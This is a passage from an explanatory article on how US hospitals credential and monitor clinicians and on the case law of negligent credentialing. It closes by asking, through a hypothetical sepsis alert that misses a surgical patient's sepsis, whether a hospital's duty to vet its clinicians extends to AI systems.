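# Credentialing AI systems the way hospitals credential clinicians

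## How hospitals credential and monitor clinicians

Before a clinician treats patients at a hospital, the hospital verifies their identity, licence, training and record. This is called credentialing. In the United States, the hospital also decides which treatments and procedures the clinician may carry out there, which is called privileging. A state licence does not replace either step. It covers the practice of medicine in general, so a family doctor and a heart surgeon can hold the same one, and the hospital must decide what each of them may do there. After granting privileges, the hospital watches the clinician's first cases, keeps reviewing performance data, and decides every few years whether to renew. In many states, patients can sue a hospital that does this carelessly. Hospitals now also use AI systems for some clinical work, and their procedure for clinicians is an obvious model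 for vetting those systems.

### Who sets the rules

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, generally pays only hospitals that meet federal rules called the Conditions of Participation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *§ 482.12 Condition of participation* (2015), part of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), requires every hospital to have a governing body, usually a board of directors or trustees, that is "legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital". The board determines which categories of practitioner can join the medical staff and appoints members after considering the existing members' recommendations. Section 482.22 requires the medical staff, the hospital's doctors organised as a body with its own bylaws, to examine each candidate's credentials, make a recommendation to the board, and periodically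 appraise current members. Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* sets out this federal text beside the matching accreditation standards.

The federal rules leave most of the method open, and the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most US hospitals, specifies much of it. Its standards get much of their force from the fact that a hospital can use accreditation to show the government that it meets the Conditions. The Commission's surveyors arrive unannounced, interview staff, watch care and read files.

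Those standards changed on 1 January 2026. The number of hospital requirements fell from 1,551 to 774, according to Karen Vargas of the Joint Commission's standards interpretation group (Vargas (2026), in *Joint Commission Update 2026*). The standards in the medical staff chapter also have new numbers, so guidance written before 2026 cites the old ones.

Each hospital's own bylaws and policies cover what the national requirements leave open, including the criteria for each privilege, the time limit for deciding on an application, and the length and method of the early reviews. Surveyors check a hospital against both its bylaws and the national requirements.

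### From application to appointment

Dr. Petrie is a hypothetical vascular surgeon, a specialist in operations on blood vessels. She is board-certified in her specialty, has practised for eight years, and is moving to a new state to join a mid-sized community hospital. She needs a licence from the new state's medical board before the hospital can appoint her.

Most institutions then use a two-step application, according to *Credentialing* (2022), an entry in the online medical reference StatPearls. A short pre-application screens out people who don't meet the minimum requirements. It covers licence restrictions, disciplinary action, criminal history, board certification and general health. Dr. Petrie passes, completes the full form and signs a statement that everything in it is true. She can later lose her privileges over a misstatement or omission. She must also state that no health problem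 could affect her ability to do the work she is requesting privileges for. The hospital must confirm that she is the person in the documents, so someone in the medical staff office checks her passport or driving licence.

A hospital gives little weight to a surgeon's own copies of her diplomas. Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025), which took effect in 2026, require it to verify her current licence, relevant training and current competence in writing and "from the primary source whenever feasible". Staff therefore contact her medical school, her residency programme and the state boards. The hospital may also use a credentials verification organisation, an outside agency that makes these checks for hospitals. The checks guard against fraud, and StatPearls notes many cases of people who worked in hospitals with bogus certificates and falsified experience. The hospital checks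 the licence again whenever it grants, renews or revises privileges, and on the date the licence expires.

The hospital also queries the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that Congress created to protect the public. It records malpractice cases, loss of hospital privileges, suspended or revoked licences, and expulsions from Medicare. Hospitals and licensing agencies can search it, but patients cannot. A clean result is some evidence in Dr. Petrie's favour, but the Data Bank contains only what has been reported to it. After a first query, a hospital can sign up for continuous notification instead of querying again at each renewal, and Vargas confirms that surveyors accept this.

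The hospital then collects references, which the Joint Commission wants from someone in the applicant's professional discipline who has personal knowledge of their ability to practise. The references have to cover clinical knowledge, technical skill, judgment, communication, interpersonal skills and professionalism. Credentialing staff also look for patterns in the file. StatPearls lists marked gaps in practice, short stays at several hospitals, and reluctance to let the hospital contact a previous employer.

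Now that the hospital knows who Dr. Petrie is, it has to decide what she may do. Suppose she requests privileges for three procedures: open repair of an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge) in the abdominal aorta, carotid endarterectomy, which clears a narrowed artery in the neck, and placement of a stent graft in the aorta inside the chest. The hospital judges each request by criteria that its medical staff has recommended and its board has approved. These must include licence, specific training, physical ability, peer recommendation and, where available, performance data from the hospital where she works now. Joint Commission rules also require the hospital to consider whether it has the space, equipment, staff and money to support each privilege. This hospital lacks the imaging equipment for chest stent grafts, so she withdraws the third request, regardless of her skill at the procedure.

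Every practitioner who provides or orders care must stay within the privileges the hospital has granted, according to *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a summary by NAMSS, the credentialing professionals' association. The surgical service keeps a current roster of surgeons' privileges, so an operating-room nurse can check at two in the morning whether a surgeon is allowed to repair an aneurysm.

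Dr. Petrie's file then goes to a credentials committee, typically made up of doctors from different departments, which discusses any malpractice claims or other problems and makes a recommendation. The board makes the decision. For straightforward applicants, hospitals can shorten the wait by letting a committee of at least two voting board members decide. A successful challenge to a licence, or an involuntary loss of privileges elsewhere, usually rules this out. While a new applicant waits, the chief executive can also grant temporary privileges for up to 120 days on the recommendation of the medical staff president. A doctor turned down on quality grounds can request a hearing before a committee that includes impartial peers, and then appeal.

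Clinicians who serve a hospital's patients remotely can skip much of this. The radiologist who reads Dr. Petrie's emergency scans overnight, for example, may be in another state and work for another hospital. The board may then rely on the distant hospital's credentialing and privileging decisions if a written agreement meets certain conditions. The distant hospital must take part in Medicare and supply a current list of the radiologist's privileges, and the radiologist needs a licence that the patients' state recognises. The Joint Commission guide also requires the hospital receiving the service to review the radiologist's work and report at least adverse events and complaints to the distant hospital.

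### Focused evaluation of new privileges

Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) is the first step in which the hospital looks at Dr. Petrie's work with its own patients, since the earlier steps rely on documents and other people's opinions. Joint Commission standard MS.18.02.01 (formerly MS.08.01.01) requires "a period of focused professional practice evaluation" for "all initially requested privileges". The hospital must define in advance its criteria for monitoring, how it will draw up a plan specific to the privilege, how it will set the duration, and when it will bring in an outside reviewer.

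No clinician is exempt from this evaluation. Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, a published answer to hospitals' questions, states, "There is no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation." Dr. Petrie's eight good years elsewhere do not excuse her, and a famous professor of surgery would also be evaluated. The evaluation begins when she receives privileges of any sort, so if she gets temporary ones in March and the board confirms her in May, it runs from March.

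The standard sets no fixed number of cases. StatPearls gives 5 to 15 proctored cases for a newly trained vascular surgeon, meaning cases that an experienced colleague observes directly. Dr. Petrie's hospital might have a senior surgeon observe her first eight operations and a second reviewer read the charts of the next ten. The hospital must use cases from its own wards and theatres. When a doctor does little work there, data from another Medicare-certified hospital where the doctor holds the same privileges can supplement the local cases but cannot replace them, because the review assesses competence in a given privilege at a given place.

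Two years later the hospital buys the imaging equipment and Dr. Petrie asks again for chest stent grafts. She then has a new focused evaluation (FPPE) for that privilege alone. Some hospitals also call new members "provisional" for a year or more. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer at the health-law firm Horty Springer, warns them against equating that status with FPPE.

### Ongoing evaluation, concerns and renewal

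After the first review, Dr. Petrie moves into ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), like every other privileged clinician. Standard MS.18.02.03 (formerly MS.08.01.03) requires "a clearly defined process that facilitates the periodic evaluation" of each practitioner. Individual departments choose the data, and the organised medical staff approves the choice. The hospital must use the results in deciding "whether to continue, limit, or revoke" existing privileges. The standard sets no interval for these reviews, but Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, guidance that predates the renumbering, sets a maximum of 12 months between reviews of the data. The hospital system AdventHealth (2025) uses the same interval in its policy, which also states that a clinician in routine OPPE is not "under investigation" for reporting purposes.

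What the hospital measures makes a large difference. For Dr. Petrie, it might track infections after surgery and length of stay, and have a colleague read a sample of her charts. The Joint Commission guidance cautions that numbers alone may only show whether some information is present. For example, counting how many of her patients had a signed history and examination within 24 hours of admission doesn't show whether the operation was a good idea. To judge that, the guidance recommends a reviewer with essentially equal qualifications, in her case presumably another vascular surgeon.

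Suppose that in Dr. Petrie's third year, two of her patients have strokes soon after carotid surgery. The hospital would open a second type of focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE). UCSF, the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco, calls this a "For Cause" FPPE to distinguish it from the initial FPPE that every new applicant gets. A specific concern triggers it, and the hospital tailors it to the individual, with proctoring or coaching as needed. Both types fall under MS.18.02.01, which requires the hospital to define its triggers beforehand. A trigger can be a single incident or a trend. Reviewers would examine Dr. Petrie's carotid operations. They might find bad luck, a fault in technique that coaching can fix, or grounds for withdrawing her privilege to perform them.

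Privileges also expire. The Joint Commission lets hospitals grant them for up to three years, or less where law or regulation requires it. The federal Medicare agency recommends an appraisal at least every 24 months where state law sets no timetable. At renewal, the hospital checks the clinician's licence and the National Practitioner Data Bank again and reviews the clinician's performance there. It needs new peer references only if it has too little data of its own.

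| Step | Medicare Conditions (42 CFR) | Joint Commission, 2026 | Hospital's bylaws and policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking credentials | Medical staff examines them: 482.22(a)(2) | Written checks at the source: MS.17.01.03 | Qualifications for appointment |
| Setting privileges | Selection by character, competence, training, experience and judgment: 482.12(a)(6) | Required criteria: MS.17.02.01 | Procedures listed, criteria for each |
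| Appointing | Board decides after hearing the medical staff: 482.12(a)(2) | Same division of roles: MS.17.01.03, LD.11.01.01 | Time limit for a decision |
| First cases | No FPPE requirement by name | FPPE: MS.18.02.01 | Number of cases, method, triggers |
| Routine review | Periodic appraisal: 482.22(a)(1) | OPPE: MS.18.02.03, data reviewed at least every 12 months | Measures for each department |
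| Renewal | 24 months recommended | Three years at most | Any shorter term |

### The same steps for an AI system

AI systems in hospitals do several jobs. Risk alerts scan patients' records and warn staff when, for example, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) looks likely. Image readers mark suspected bleeds or tumours on scans. Note-writing tools turn a recorded consultation into a draft for the patient's file, and chat assistants answer questions from staff or patients in ordinary language. Agents can order tests or send messages through the hospital's software, with or without a person approving each step.

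It is unclear how any of these systems could follow Dr. Petrie's path. A sepsis alert has no residency programme for the hospital to contact, and an agent that can do fifty things needs some equivalent of her list of procedures. Even for a surgeon, a hospital can verify training, query the Data Bank and collect references without anyone there having seen her operate. Only focused and ongoing evaluation depend on her actual work, and a careless hospital can reduce even those to counting signatures. Credentialing AI therefore raises the questions of what each step would involve for software and whether hospitals and other deployers, if the law required the steps, would test their systems or only keep files on them.

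## The hospital's legal duty to vet its doctors

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a patient injured by a surgeon in an American hospital could usually sue the surgeon but not the hospital. Many hospitals were charities, which a rule called charitable immunity protected from lawsuits, and most of their doctors were not their employees. Judges gradually abandoned charitable immunity and then, in a series of decisions from 1965 on, made hospitals liable for their own carelessness in choosing and supervising doctors, which lawyers call corporate negligence. In one form of it, negligent credentialing, a hospital grants or continues privileges for a doctor it knew, or should have known, was unfit.

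### Why patients could not sue

Massachusetts judges gave Massachusetts General Hospital immunity in 1876, and other states had similar rules. One common argument was that donors had given a hospital's money in trust for the sick, so paying damages would divert it from its purpose. Critics replied that this assumed the conclusion, because compensating people a charity has injured may be a proper use of its money.

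Under the principle of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but generally not for that of independent contractors. Suppose that Dr. Petrie, the vascular surgeon, runs her own practice and bills her patients herself. On the older view, the hospital supplied her with a room, nurses and equipment, and she alone treated the patient. Hospitals could also argue that, because the law allowed only licensed individuals to practise medicine, a corporation had no right to tell her how to operate.

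New York's highest court rejected much of this picture in 1957. Judge Fuld pointed out that hospitals employed large staffs of doctors and nurses, charged for treatment and sued patients over unpaid bills, so patients expected the hospital itself to try to cure them. Courts also began to hold hospitals liable for doctors who only appeared to be hospital staff, a doctrine called ostensible agency. Neither the 1957 ruling nor this doctrine helped a patient who had chosen her own surgeon and knew that the surgeon practiced independently.

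### Darling and the duty to supervise

The Illinois Supreme Court changed this in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in an opinion by Justice Schaefer. On 5 November 1960, Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game. Dr. John Alexander, who was on emergency call at the hospital, applied traction and put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain. The toes sticking out of the cast swelled and darkened, then turned cold and numb.

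Alexander notched the cast the next evening, cut it back about three inches the day after, and on 8 November split it with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. A witness described the stench in the room as the worst he had smelled since World War II. Darling stayed in the hospital until 19 November, when he moved to one in St. Louis. The head of orthopaedic surgery there found a large amount of dead tissue, which he attributed to the leg swelling or bleeding against the tight cast. Several operations failed to save the leg, and he amputated it eight inches below the knee.

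Alexander settled for $40,000. The jury awarded $150,000 against the hospital, and the court subtracted the settlement. On appeal, the hospital argued that it was "powerless under the law to forbid or command any act by a physician". It said it had to choose doctors with reasonable care and otherwise give the care customary among hospitals in its community.

The court upheld the verdict on two grounds. The jury could reasonably have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses at the bedside who could recognise the danger and report it, first to the doctor and then, if he did nothing, to the hospital authorities. It could also have found the hospital negligent for not reviewing Alexander's work or requiring him to consult a colleague. Later courts treat Darling's case as the origin of negligent credentialing, but both grounds concerned the hospital's supervision while a patient was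 getting worse, not its decision to appoint Alexander.

The decision also settled what evidence a jury could use to judge a hospital. Darling's lawyers introduced the state's licensing regulations, the national accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws, and argued that these defined the hospital's duty, so breaking them was enough for liability. The hospital argued that local custom defined it. Schaefer rejected both positions, holding that the documents and evidence of custom helped the jury decide "what was feasible and what the defendant knew or should have known" but were not conclusive. On custom, he relied on *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A hospital can therefore be negligent even if it follows the same practices as every other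 hospital.

The hospital asked the court to cut the $110,000 judgment to $100,000, the limit of its insurance. The court refused and abolished charitable immunity in Illinois, reasoning that the old rule let a charity set its own liability by choosing how much insurance to buy.

### Selecting doctors and reviewing them

Sixteen years later, the Wisconsin case *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hosp* (Justice Coffey, 1981) dealt with a hospital's decision to appoint a doctor. In July 1975, Dr. Lester Salinsky tried to remove a broken pin from James Johnson's hip and damaged the main nerve and artery of the thigh, permanently paralysing some of its muscles.

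Salinsky applied to Misericordia, a Milwaukee hospital, in March 1973. He wrote that no hospital had ever suspended, reduced or revoked his privileges, and he left the questions about malpractice insurance blank. But another Milwaukee hospital had withdrawn his privileges for hip surgery two months earlier, after a report of "continued flagrant bad practices". A third hospital had turned him down in 1971, and two of the hospitals he listed had no record of him. By the time Misericordia approved him, patients had filed seven malpractice suits against him in the county court.

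Misericordia checked none of this. Its staff coordinator contacted none of Salinsky's references, and its medical director told a meeting that the hospital had no working credentials committee. Salinsky himself signed the part of the form recording his approval, and the hospital soon made him chief of staff. The jury assessed damages of $405,000 and put 80 percent of the fault on the hospital and 20 percent on Salinsky.

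The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Johnson only had to show that Misericordia had not made a reasonable effort, judged by what the average hospital does, to find out whether Salinsky was qualified. It rejected the hospital's argument that Johnson had to prove Salinsky was already incompetent when appointed and that the hospital knew or should have known this. The law treated a hospital that had not made a reasonable effort to check as knowing everything a proper inquiry would have uncovered. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and it prevents a hospital from using its own ignorance as a defense.

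Coffey also listed the minimum a hospital should do. Everything on the list is a check on documents or reputation, and almost all of it appears in the credentialing process Dr. Petrie went through. One item goes a little further and has the hospital also question peers the applicant did not name.

A hospital that skips these checks is not always liable. Coffey cites a 1975 Michigan case in which a hospital had failed to check a neurosurgeon's references. The court found the hospital negligent but not liable, because a reasonable investigation would have shown that he was qualified and the hospital would have appointed him anyway.

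The duty continues after appointment. In California, Sophia Elam sued College Park Hospital after Martin Schur, an independent podiatrist she had chosen herself, operated on bunions and hammer toes on both her feet. In *Elam v. College Park Hospital* (1982), Justice Work wrote that the hospital had verified Schur's degree, his licence and his privileges at two other hospitals before appointing him. A committee reviewed patients' charts every month, including his, and had never reported a concern. But about four and a half months before Elam's operation, the hospital learned that another patient, Bailey, had sued him. She had seen him about a callus on her left foot. According to expert testimony in her case, he operated extensively on both feet and billed for procedures he never performed.

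The trial judge had dismissed Elam's claim against the hospital without a trial. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that a hospital must use reasonable care in both selecting and reviewing its staff. A jury would have to decide whether the Bailey suit should have prompted an investigation, whether the committee's routine reviews were careful, and whether a careful review would have ended Schur's privileges. Dr. Petrie's hospital would face the same questions if it ignored the two strokes among her carotid patients and a third patient then had a stroke.

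### The four duties in Pennsylvania

Justice Zappala (1991), in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, grouped the duties that courts had recognised into four. Linda Thompson arrived at the hospital after her car collided with a school bus. She had heart disease and was taking a blood thinner. The doctor in charge of her care, a general practitioner, had no specific training in dosing such drugs and consulted a cardiologist by telephone. Over three days she bled into her brain and lost the use of her left side. The hospital's own rules made its medical staff responsible for seeing that doctors called in consultants when necessary. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital has these duties to its patients:

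- to use reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment
- to select and retain only competent doctors
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls, as far as patient care is concerned
- to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies to ensure good care.

The court allowed Thompson to go to trial because a jury could find that the hospital had supervised her care negligently. The duties are also non-delegable, so a hospital can ask its medical staff to do the work but remains liable if they do it badly. Zappala limited the doctrine by requiring the patient to prove that the hospital had actual or constructive knowledge of the problem that caused the harm, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

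Negligent credentialing falls under a hospital's duty to select and retain competent doctors. The Darling case concerned the duty to oversee them. The duty to maintain equipment is the oldest and least controversial of the hospital's four duties, and it becomes important when a hospital uses an AI system.

### What the patient has to prove

States word the test for negligent credentialing differently, but a patient generally has to prove that:

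- the hospital owed its patients a duty of reasonable care in choosing and keeping doctors
- the hospital breached that duty, usually by the testimony of experts on how hospitals run their credentialing
- the hospital knew the doctor was unfit, or would have known if it had looked
- the doctor committed malpractice while using the privileges in question
- the hospital's carelessness caused the injury, because a careful hospital would not have let this doctor perform this treatment.

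A patient who sues a hospital for failing to vet a surgeon must also prove that the surgeon committed malpractice, even though the claim concerns the hospital's own fault. If the surgeon operates with proper skill and the patient has a stroke anyway, the hospital's failure to check the surgeon's references did not cause the stroke.

In *Walling v. Brenya* (2022), Ohio's supreme court treated negligent credentialing as a separate claim from malpractice, but held that it cannot go forward unless the parties stipulate that the doctor committed malpractice or a court finds that he did, beforehand or at the same time. Settling with the doctor without such a stipulation can therefore end the case against the hospital. In Johnson's Wisconsin case, Salinsky had settled for $140,000 before trial, but the jury still decided whether he had been negligent.

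Jean Frigo's suit against Silver Cross Hospital in Illinois shows how a patient can prove all of this. Frigo was a critical care nurse with diabetes. In October 1998, Dr. Paul Kirchner, a podiatrist, operated on a bunion on her left foot. She developed a severe infection, and in August 1999 surgeons amputated the foot. A jury awarded her $7,775,668, which the judge reduced by the $900,000 that Kirchner had paid to settle. The state's appellate court upheld the verdict in 2007, and the Illinois Supreme Court denied the hospital's request for a further appeal in *Frigo v. Silver Cross Hosp. & Medical Centers* (2008).

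Frigo first sued over the surgery. She learned only during the lawsuit that Silver Cross had granted Kirchner the more advanced "category II" surgical privileges needed for the operation, although he did not meet the requirements for them. She then added the negligent credentialing claim. The hospital didn't dispute that it owed her a duty, so the parties argued over the rest of the claim.

To show breach, her lawyers compared Kirchner's record with the hospital's rules. When he applied in 1992, the rules required additional postgraduate surgical training, such as an approved surgical residency or board certification. He had neither. He had done one year of primary care residency, and his log showed five or six category II foot procedures. In 1993 the hospital tightened the rules to require a 12-month surgical residency, a written examination and reports of 30 recent operations. He met none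 of the new training requirements either, but the hospital renewed his privileges in 1998. Its chief executive testified that the medical staff thought Kirchner qualified under a grandfather clause for doctors appointed under the older rules, but the rules had no such clause.

The hospital's knowledge was easy to establish because its former vice-president of medical affairs testified that by 1995 he knew Kirchner had not completed a surgical residency and was not board certified.

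On malpractice, Frigo's experts testified that Kirchner should never have performed elective surgery on her foot while she had an infected ulcer at the site, because cutting through it carried the infection into the wound. He also let her walk on the foot, and the bone broke within weeks. He later tried to remove the screw he had put in but could not find it. The hospital's experts blamed the amputation on Charcot disease, a condition that destroys the bones of the foot in some people with diabetes, but the jury believed Frigo's experts.

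Her podiatry expert linked the injury to the missing training, testifying that a surgical residency teaches how to recognise and treat these complications. The appellate court also reasoned that Kirchner couldn't have operated on her at Silver Cross without category II privileges.

The hospital's best argument was Kirchner's record. It had monitored him for his first 11 months, and over six years he had performed hundreds of operations there without any known incident or complaint. The court gave this little weight compared with the broken rules. That is strange if the aim is to judge a doctor's competence, because six years of operations should be better evidence than the title of his residency, provided someone examined the work closely. An absence of complaints is weak evidence that the work was good.

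The case also gives hospitals a reason to write loose rules. Silver Cross raised its standard in 1993, and Frigo then used the higher standard against it. But a hospital with vague criteria would still have to answer the accreditation standards and expert testimony about what careful hospitals do. Following those standards can help a hospital defend itself. In 1991, Alabama's supreme court accepted evidence of compliance with the Joint Commission's requirements as enough for a hospital to win without a trial.

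### How the states differ

Minnesota accepted the claim of negligent credentialing in 2007. Mary Larson had complications and a second operation after a gastric bypass. She alleged that St. Francis Medical Center should not have granted privileges to her surgeon, given his malpractice history and gaps in his education. The state's court of appeals ruled in 2006 that no such claim existed, but the supreme court reversed that ruling in *Larson v. Wasemiller* (Hanson, 2007). According to a tally drawn from that opinion, courts in 26 states, including Minnesota, had upheld the claim, and courts in Delaware and Kansas had rejected it. The tally was incomplete and omitted Ohio, for example, although Zappala had already cited a 1990 Ohio decision in favour of hospital liability.

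Some state legislatures have abolished or restricted negligent credentialing claims. In 2010, Utah's supreme court held in *Archuleta v. St. Mark's Hospital* that the state's peer review statutes did not stop patients from bringing such claims. The next year, the legislature passed a law declaring that Utah does not recognise them. Texas did not abolish the claim but made it very hard to win. Its supreme court held in 1997, in *St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital v. Agbor*, that a state law protecting peer review applies to patients' suits as well as doctors', so a patient must prove that the hospital acted with malice, not just carelessly as Misericordia did.

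| State | Can patients sue for negligent credentialing? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes | Committee deliberations are privileged, but bylaws are not |
| Wisconsin | Yes | Patient must show less care than the average hospital takes |
| California | Yes, since 1982 | Strong peer review privilege |
| Pennsylvania | Yes, since 1991 | Hospital must have had actual or constructive knowledge |
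| Ohio | Yes | A finding or stipulation of malpractice by the doctor |
| Minnesota | Yes, since 2007 | Peer review records are confidential |
| Texas | Rarely with success | Patient must prove malice |
| Utah | No, since 2011 | Statute |
| Delaware, Kansas | No, in the 2007 tally | Court decisions |

Pennsylvania's courts have recently read corporate negligence more narrowly. Lesley Corey sued Wilkes-Barre General Hospital on behalf of her husband's estate over care in its emergency department. The trial judge ended her corporate negligence claim before it reached the jury. In December 2023, a nine-judge panel of the state's Superior Court reviewed the case, and Judge King wrote the majority opinion in favour of the hospital. According to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's summary, *Corey v. Wilkes-Barre Hosp. Co., LLC*, her only expert criticised what "they" should have done. The court took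 this to mean the nurse and the emergency doctor, and found no systemic negligence by the hospital itself.

Judge Kunselman (2023) dissented, arguing that a jury should have heard the claim. Judge Olson (2023) agreed with the result but wrote that earlier decisions had caused confusion, particularly about the duty to oversee medical staff. In October 2024 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which made the ruling final. Burns White (2024), the firm that defended the hospital, presents the ruling as confirming that a patient must prove systemic negligence. Corey's claim was about emergency care, not the appointment of a doctor, but the court's reasoning makes it harder to base a claim against a hospital on one clinician's mistake.

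### Peer review privilege and federal immunity

Every state has some form of peer review privilege, which keeps a hospital's internal reviews of its clinicians out of lawsuits. The usual justification is that doctors will not criticise colleagues honestly if a patient's lawyer may later read what they wrote. The privilege is one of the main obstacles to negligent credentialing claims. *Med mal* (Heimberg, 2018), written for patients' lawyers, calls California's version the major limit on claims like Elam's.

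Confidentiality laws can make it much harder for a patient to prove that a hospital failed to vet a doctor properly. In a case that reached the Minnesota Court of Appeals, a patient's lawyers sent written questions to a man whose job had included deciding whether to grant, limit or revoke staff privileges. The trial judge refused to make him answer because state law protected the information. According to Horty Springer's summary of *Larson v. Wasemiller*, Minnesota's leading case, the state supreme court accepted that confidentiality would complicate the proof but did not think it ruled out the claim.

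Patients therefore have to build a case from records the privilege does not cover. Johnson's lawyers used the county court's public files and testimony from administrators at other hospitals. Frigo's lawyers used the hospital's bylaws and the accreditation standards. Silver Cross objected that it could not defend itself because Illinois law barred it from showing what its credentials committee had considered. The appellate court replied that the privilege covers a committee's deliberations and documents made specifically for it, but not rules a hospital writes in the ordinary course of business.

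A hospital's most informative records on its doctors, such as a senior surgeon's notes on Dr. Petrie's first eight operations, are likely to be privileged if they are part of a peer review. A patient can prove a missing residency much more easily than a careless chart review, so successful lawsuits tend to be about formal qualifications, even though the duty in Elam's case also covers the quality of ongoing review.

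Trials can also be unfair to the doctor. To prove negligent credentialing, a patient may need to tell the jury about earlier malpractice suits, and jurors may then assume that the doctor was negligent this time too. Whitmore, a Minnesota lawyer who wrote a guide to such trials, advises judges to weigh this prejudice along with the confidentiality rules. One solution is to try the malpractice claim first, and the claim against the hospital only if the patient wins.

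Federal law deals mainly with a different lawsuit, in which the doctor sues the hospital for taking privileges away. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects a hospital from damages in most such suits if it meets four conditions. If Dr. Petrie's hospital withdraws her privilege for carotid surgery, for example, it must reasonably believe that it is acting to further good care, make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give her notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify the decision. Under the Act, courts presume that the hospital met these conditions unless Dr. Petrie proves otherwise. The Act does not protect hospitals from damages in civil rights suits.

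The Act, which created the National Practitioner Data Bank, doesn't take away patients' right to sue over negligent care, and one of its provisions helps them. In a malpractice suit, a hospital that has not made the required queries is presumed to know whatever the Data Bank contained about the doctor, which is a form of constructive knowledge.

### Arguments for and against liability

Work gave the fullest defence of the duty. He reasoned that a hospital is in the best position to judge a doctor's competence because it controls who may operate in its theatres, sees the results across many patients and can act on them. Patients rely on it to do this and have no practical way to do it themselves. Frigo, a nurse for 30 years, testified that nobody told her Kirchner lacked the credentials. Work also expected the threat of liability to make hospitals examine their own conduct more carefully,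 and noted that patients would gain another source of compensation. The California Hospital Association had raised the effect on malpractice insurance, but the court thought the benefits outweighed it.

Justice Flaherty, dissenting in Thompson's case, objected that the majority was making hospitals "guarantors" of care by doctors they did not employ. He called this a "deep pocket" theory that would raise health costs, and he thought the existing rules on employees were adequate. Pennsylvania's hospital association argued that a hospital cannot realistically supervise every doctor's independent judgment day by day.

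The word "guarantors" overstates the duty. Coffey wrote that hospitals are not insurers of their doctors' competence, and a hospital that investigates with reasonable care is not liable even if the doctor turns out to be incompetent. The practical objection is stronger against the duty to oversee treatment than against the duty to check a doctor's record, which Misericordia could have done with a few telephone calls. On cost and deterrence, Work relied mainly on law review articles and Flaherty gave no figures, so the opinions do not establish whether liability makes care safer or only more expensive.

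Flaherty also saw no logical reason for the new liability to stop at hospitals, and feared that any corporation could become responsible for its independent contractors' mistakes. In 1972, Georgia's supreme court had already compared a hospital that lets an incompetent doctor practise to a car owner who lends the car to a reckless driver. The owner is at fault for lending the car, whether or not the driver is an employee.

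## Whether that duty covers AI systems

The decisions from Darling's case to Corey's concern a hospital's duties over the people who work in it. No American court appears to have decided whether a hospital is liable to a patient for carelessly choosing or keeping an AI system. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a June white paper for a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, still described formal precedent on AI liability as scarce.

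A patient's lawyer would therefore have to fit the claim into law that judges made for other purposes. Under the four duties in Thompson's case, the lawyer could argue that the AI system is staff, which the hospital must select and retain with care; equipment, which it must keep safe; or part of its procedures, which must be adequate.

### A missed alert

Suppose Dr. Petrie's 150-bed hospital buys a sepsis alert from a software company. The alert reads each patient's vital signs, lab results and age from the electronic record, calculates a risk score, and pages a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The vendor advertises that it catches 80 of every 100 cases. That figure comes from medical patients at large teaching hospitals, and the hospital never tests the alert on its own patients, many of whom are recovering from surgery. In the spring, nurses file two incident reports about surgical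 patients whose sepsis the alert missed, but nobody follows up on the reports.

In June, Ruth Hale, 64, has an abdominal operation. On her second night her temperature and pulse rise and her blood pressure falls, but her score stays below the alert threshold, so no one is paged. At 1 a.m. her nurse calls the on-call doctor about the fever. He looks up the score, sees that it is low, and decides to wait until morning. By then Hale is in septic shock, and her kidneys never recover.

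Hale can sue the doctor for malpractice under existing law. If the nurse was careless, Hale can also sue the hospital as the nurse's employer. But the nurse may have done her job properly, and the doctor may be an independent contractor with too little insurance. Hale would then need to show that the hospital breached a duty of its own in buying and keeping the alert.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) provides the closest evidence on how courts would treat Hale. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside health care. Few of the decisions involved AI, and the courts did not appear to distinguish it from ordinary software. A ruling about a badly maintained drug-ordering system could therefore influence Hale's case, even though her alert works differently.

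### AI as staff

The duty to select and retain competent doctors is the closest match to credentialing. Hale's lawyers would argue that the hospital in effect hired the alert, so it should have checked the alert's record beforehand and reviewed its performance afterwards.

Under the constructive knowledge rule from Johnson's case in Wisconsin, Hale would not have to prove that the hospital knew the alert was poor at detecting sepsis after surgery. She could win this point by showing that a reasonable inquiry, such as asking the vendor which patients it had tested the alert on, would have revealed the problem. The two incident reports would count, as the Bailey lawsuit did in Elam's case, as a reason for the hospital to look again at something it had already approved.

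Hale would also have to show what a careful hospital does, and hospitals have had little time to develop a custom. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a January 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, cites research in which 61 percent of hospitals using AI had tested it for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested it for bias. The first figure helps Hale, since her hospital had not tested for accuracy on its own data. Her hospital would reply that community hospitals usually lack the data scientists that large teaching hospitals have.

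The claim is weakest where it treats software as a clinician. A negligent credentialing claim normally depends on malpractice by the doctor. An alert has no licence and owes no professional duty of care, so it cannot commit malpractice. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) discusses employers' liability for their staff under English law and points out that AI systems are proprietary tools that distant companies design and control, not employees. An American judge could give the same reason for refusing to call an alert incompetent.

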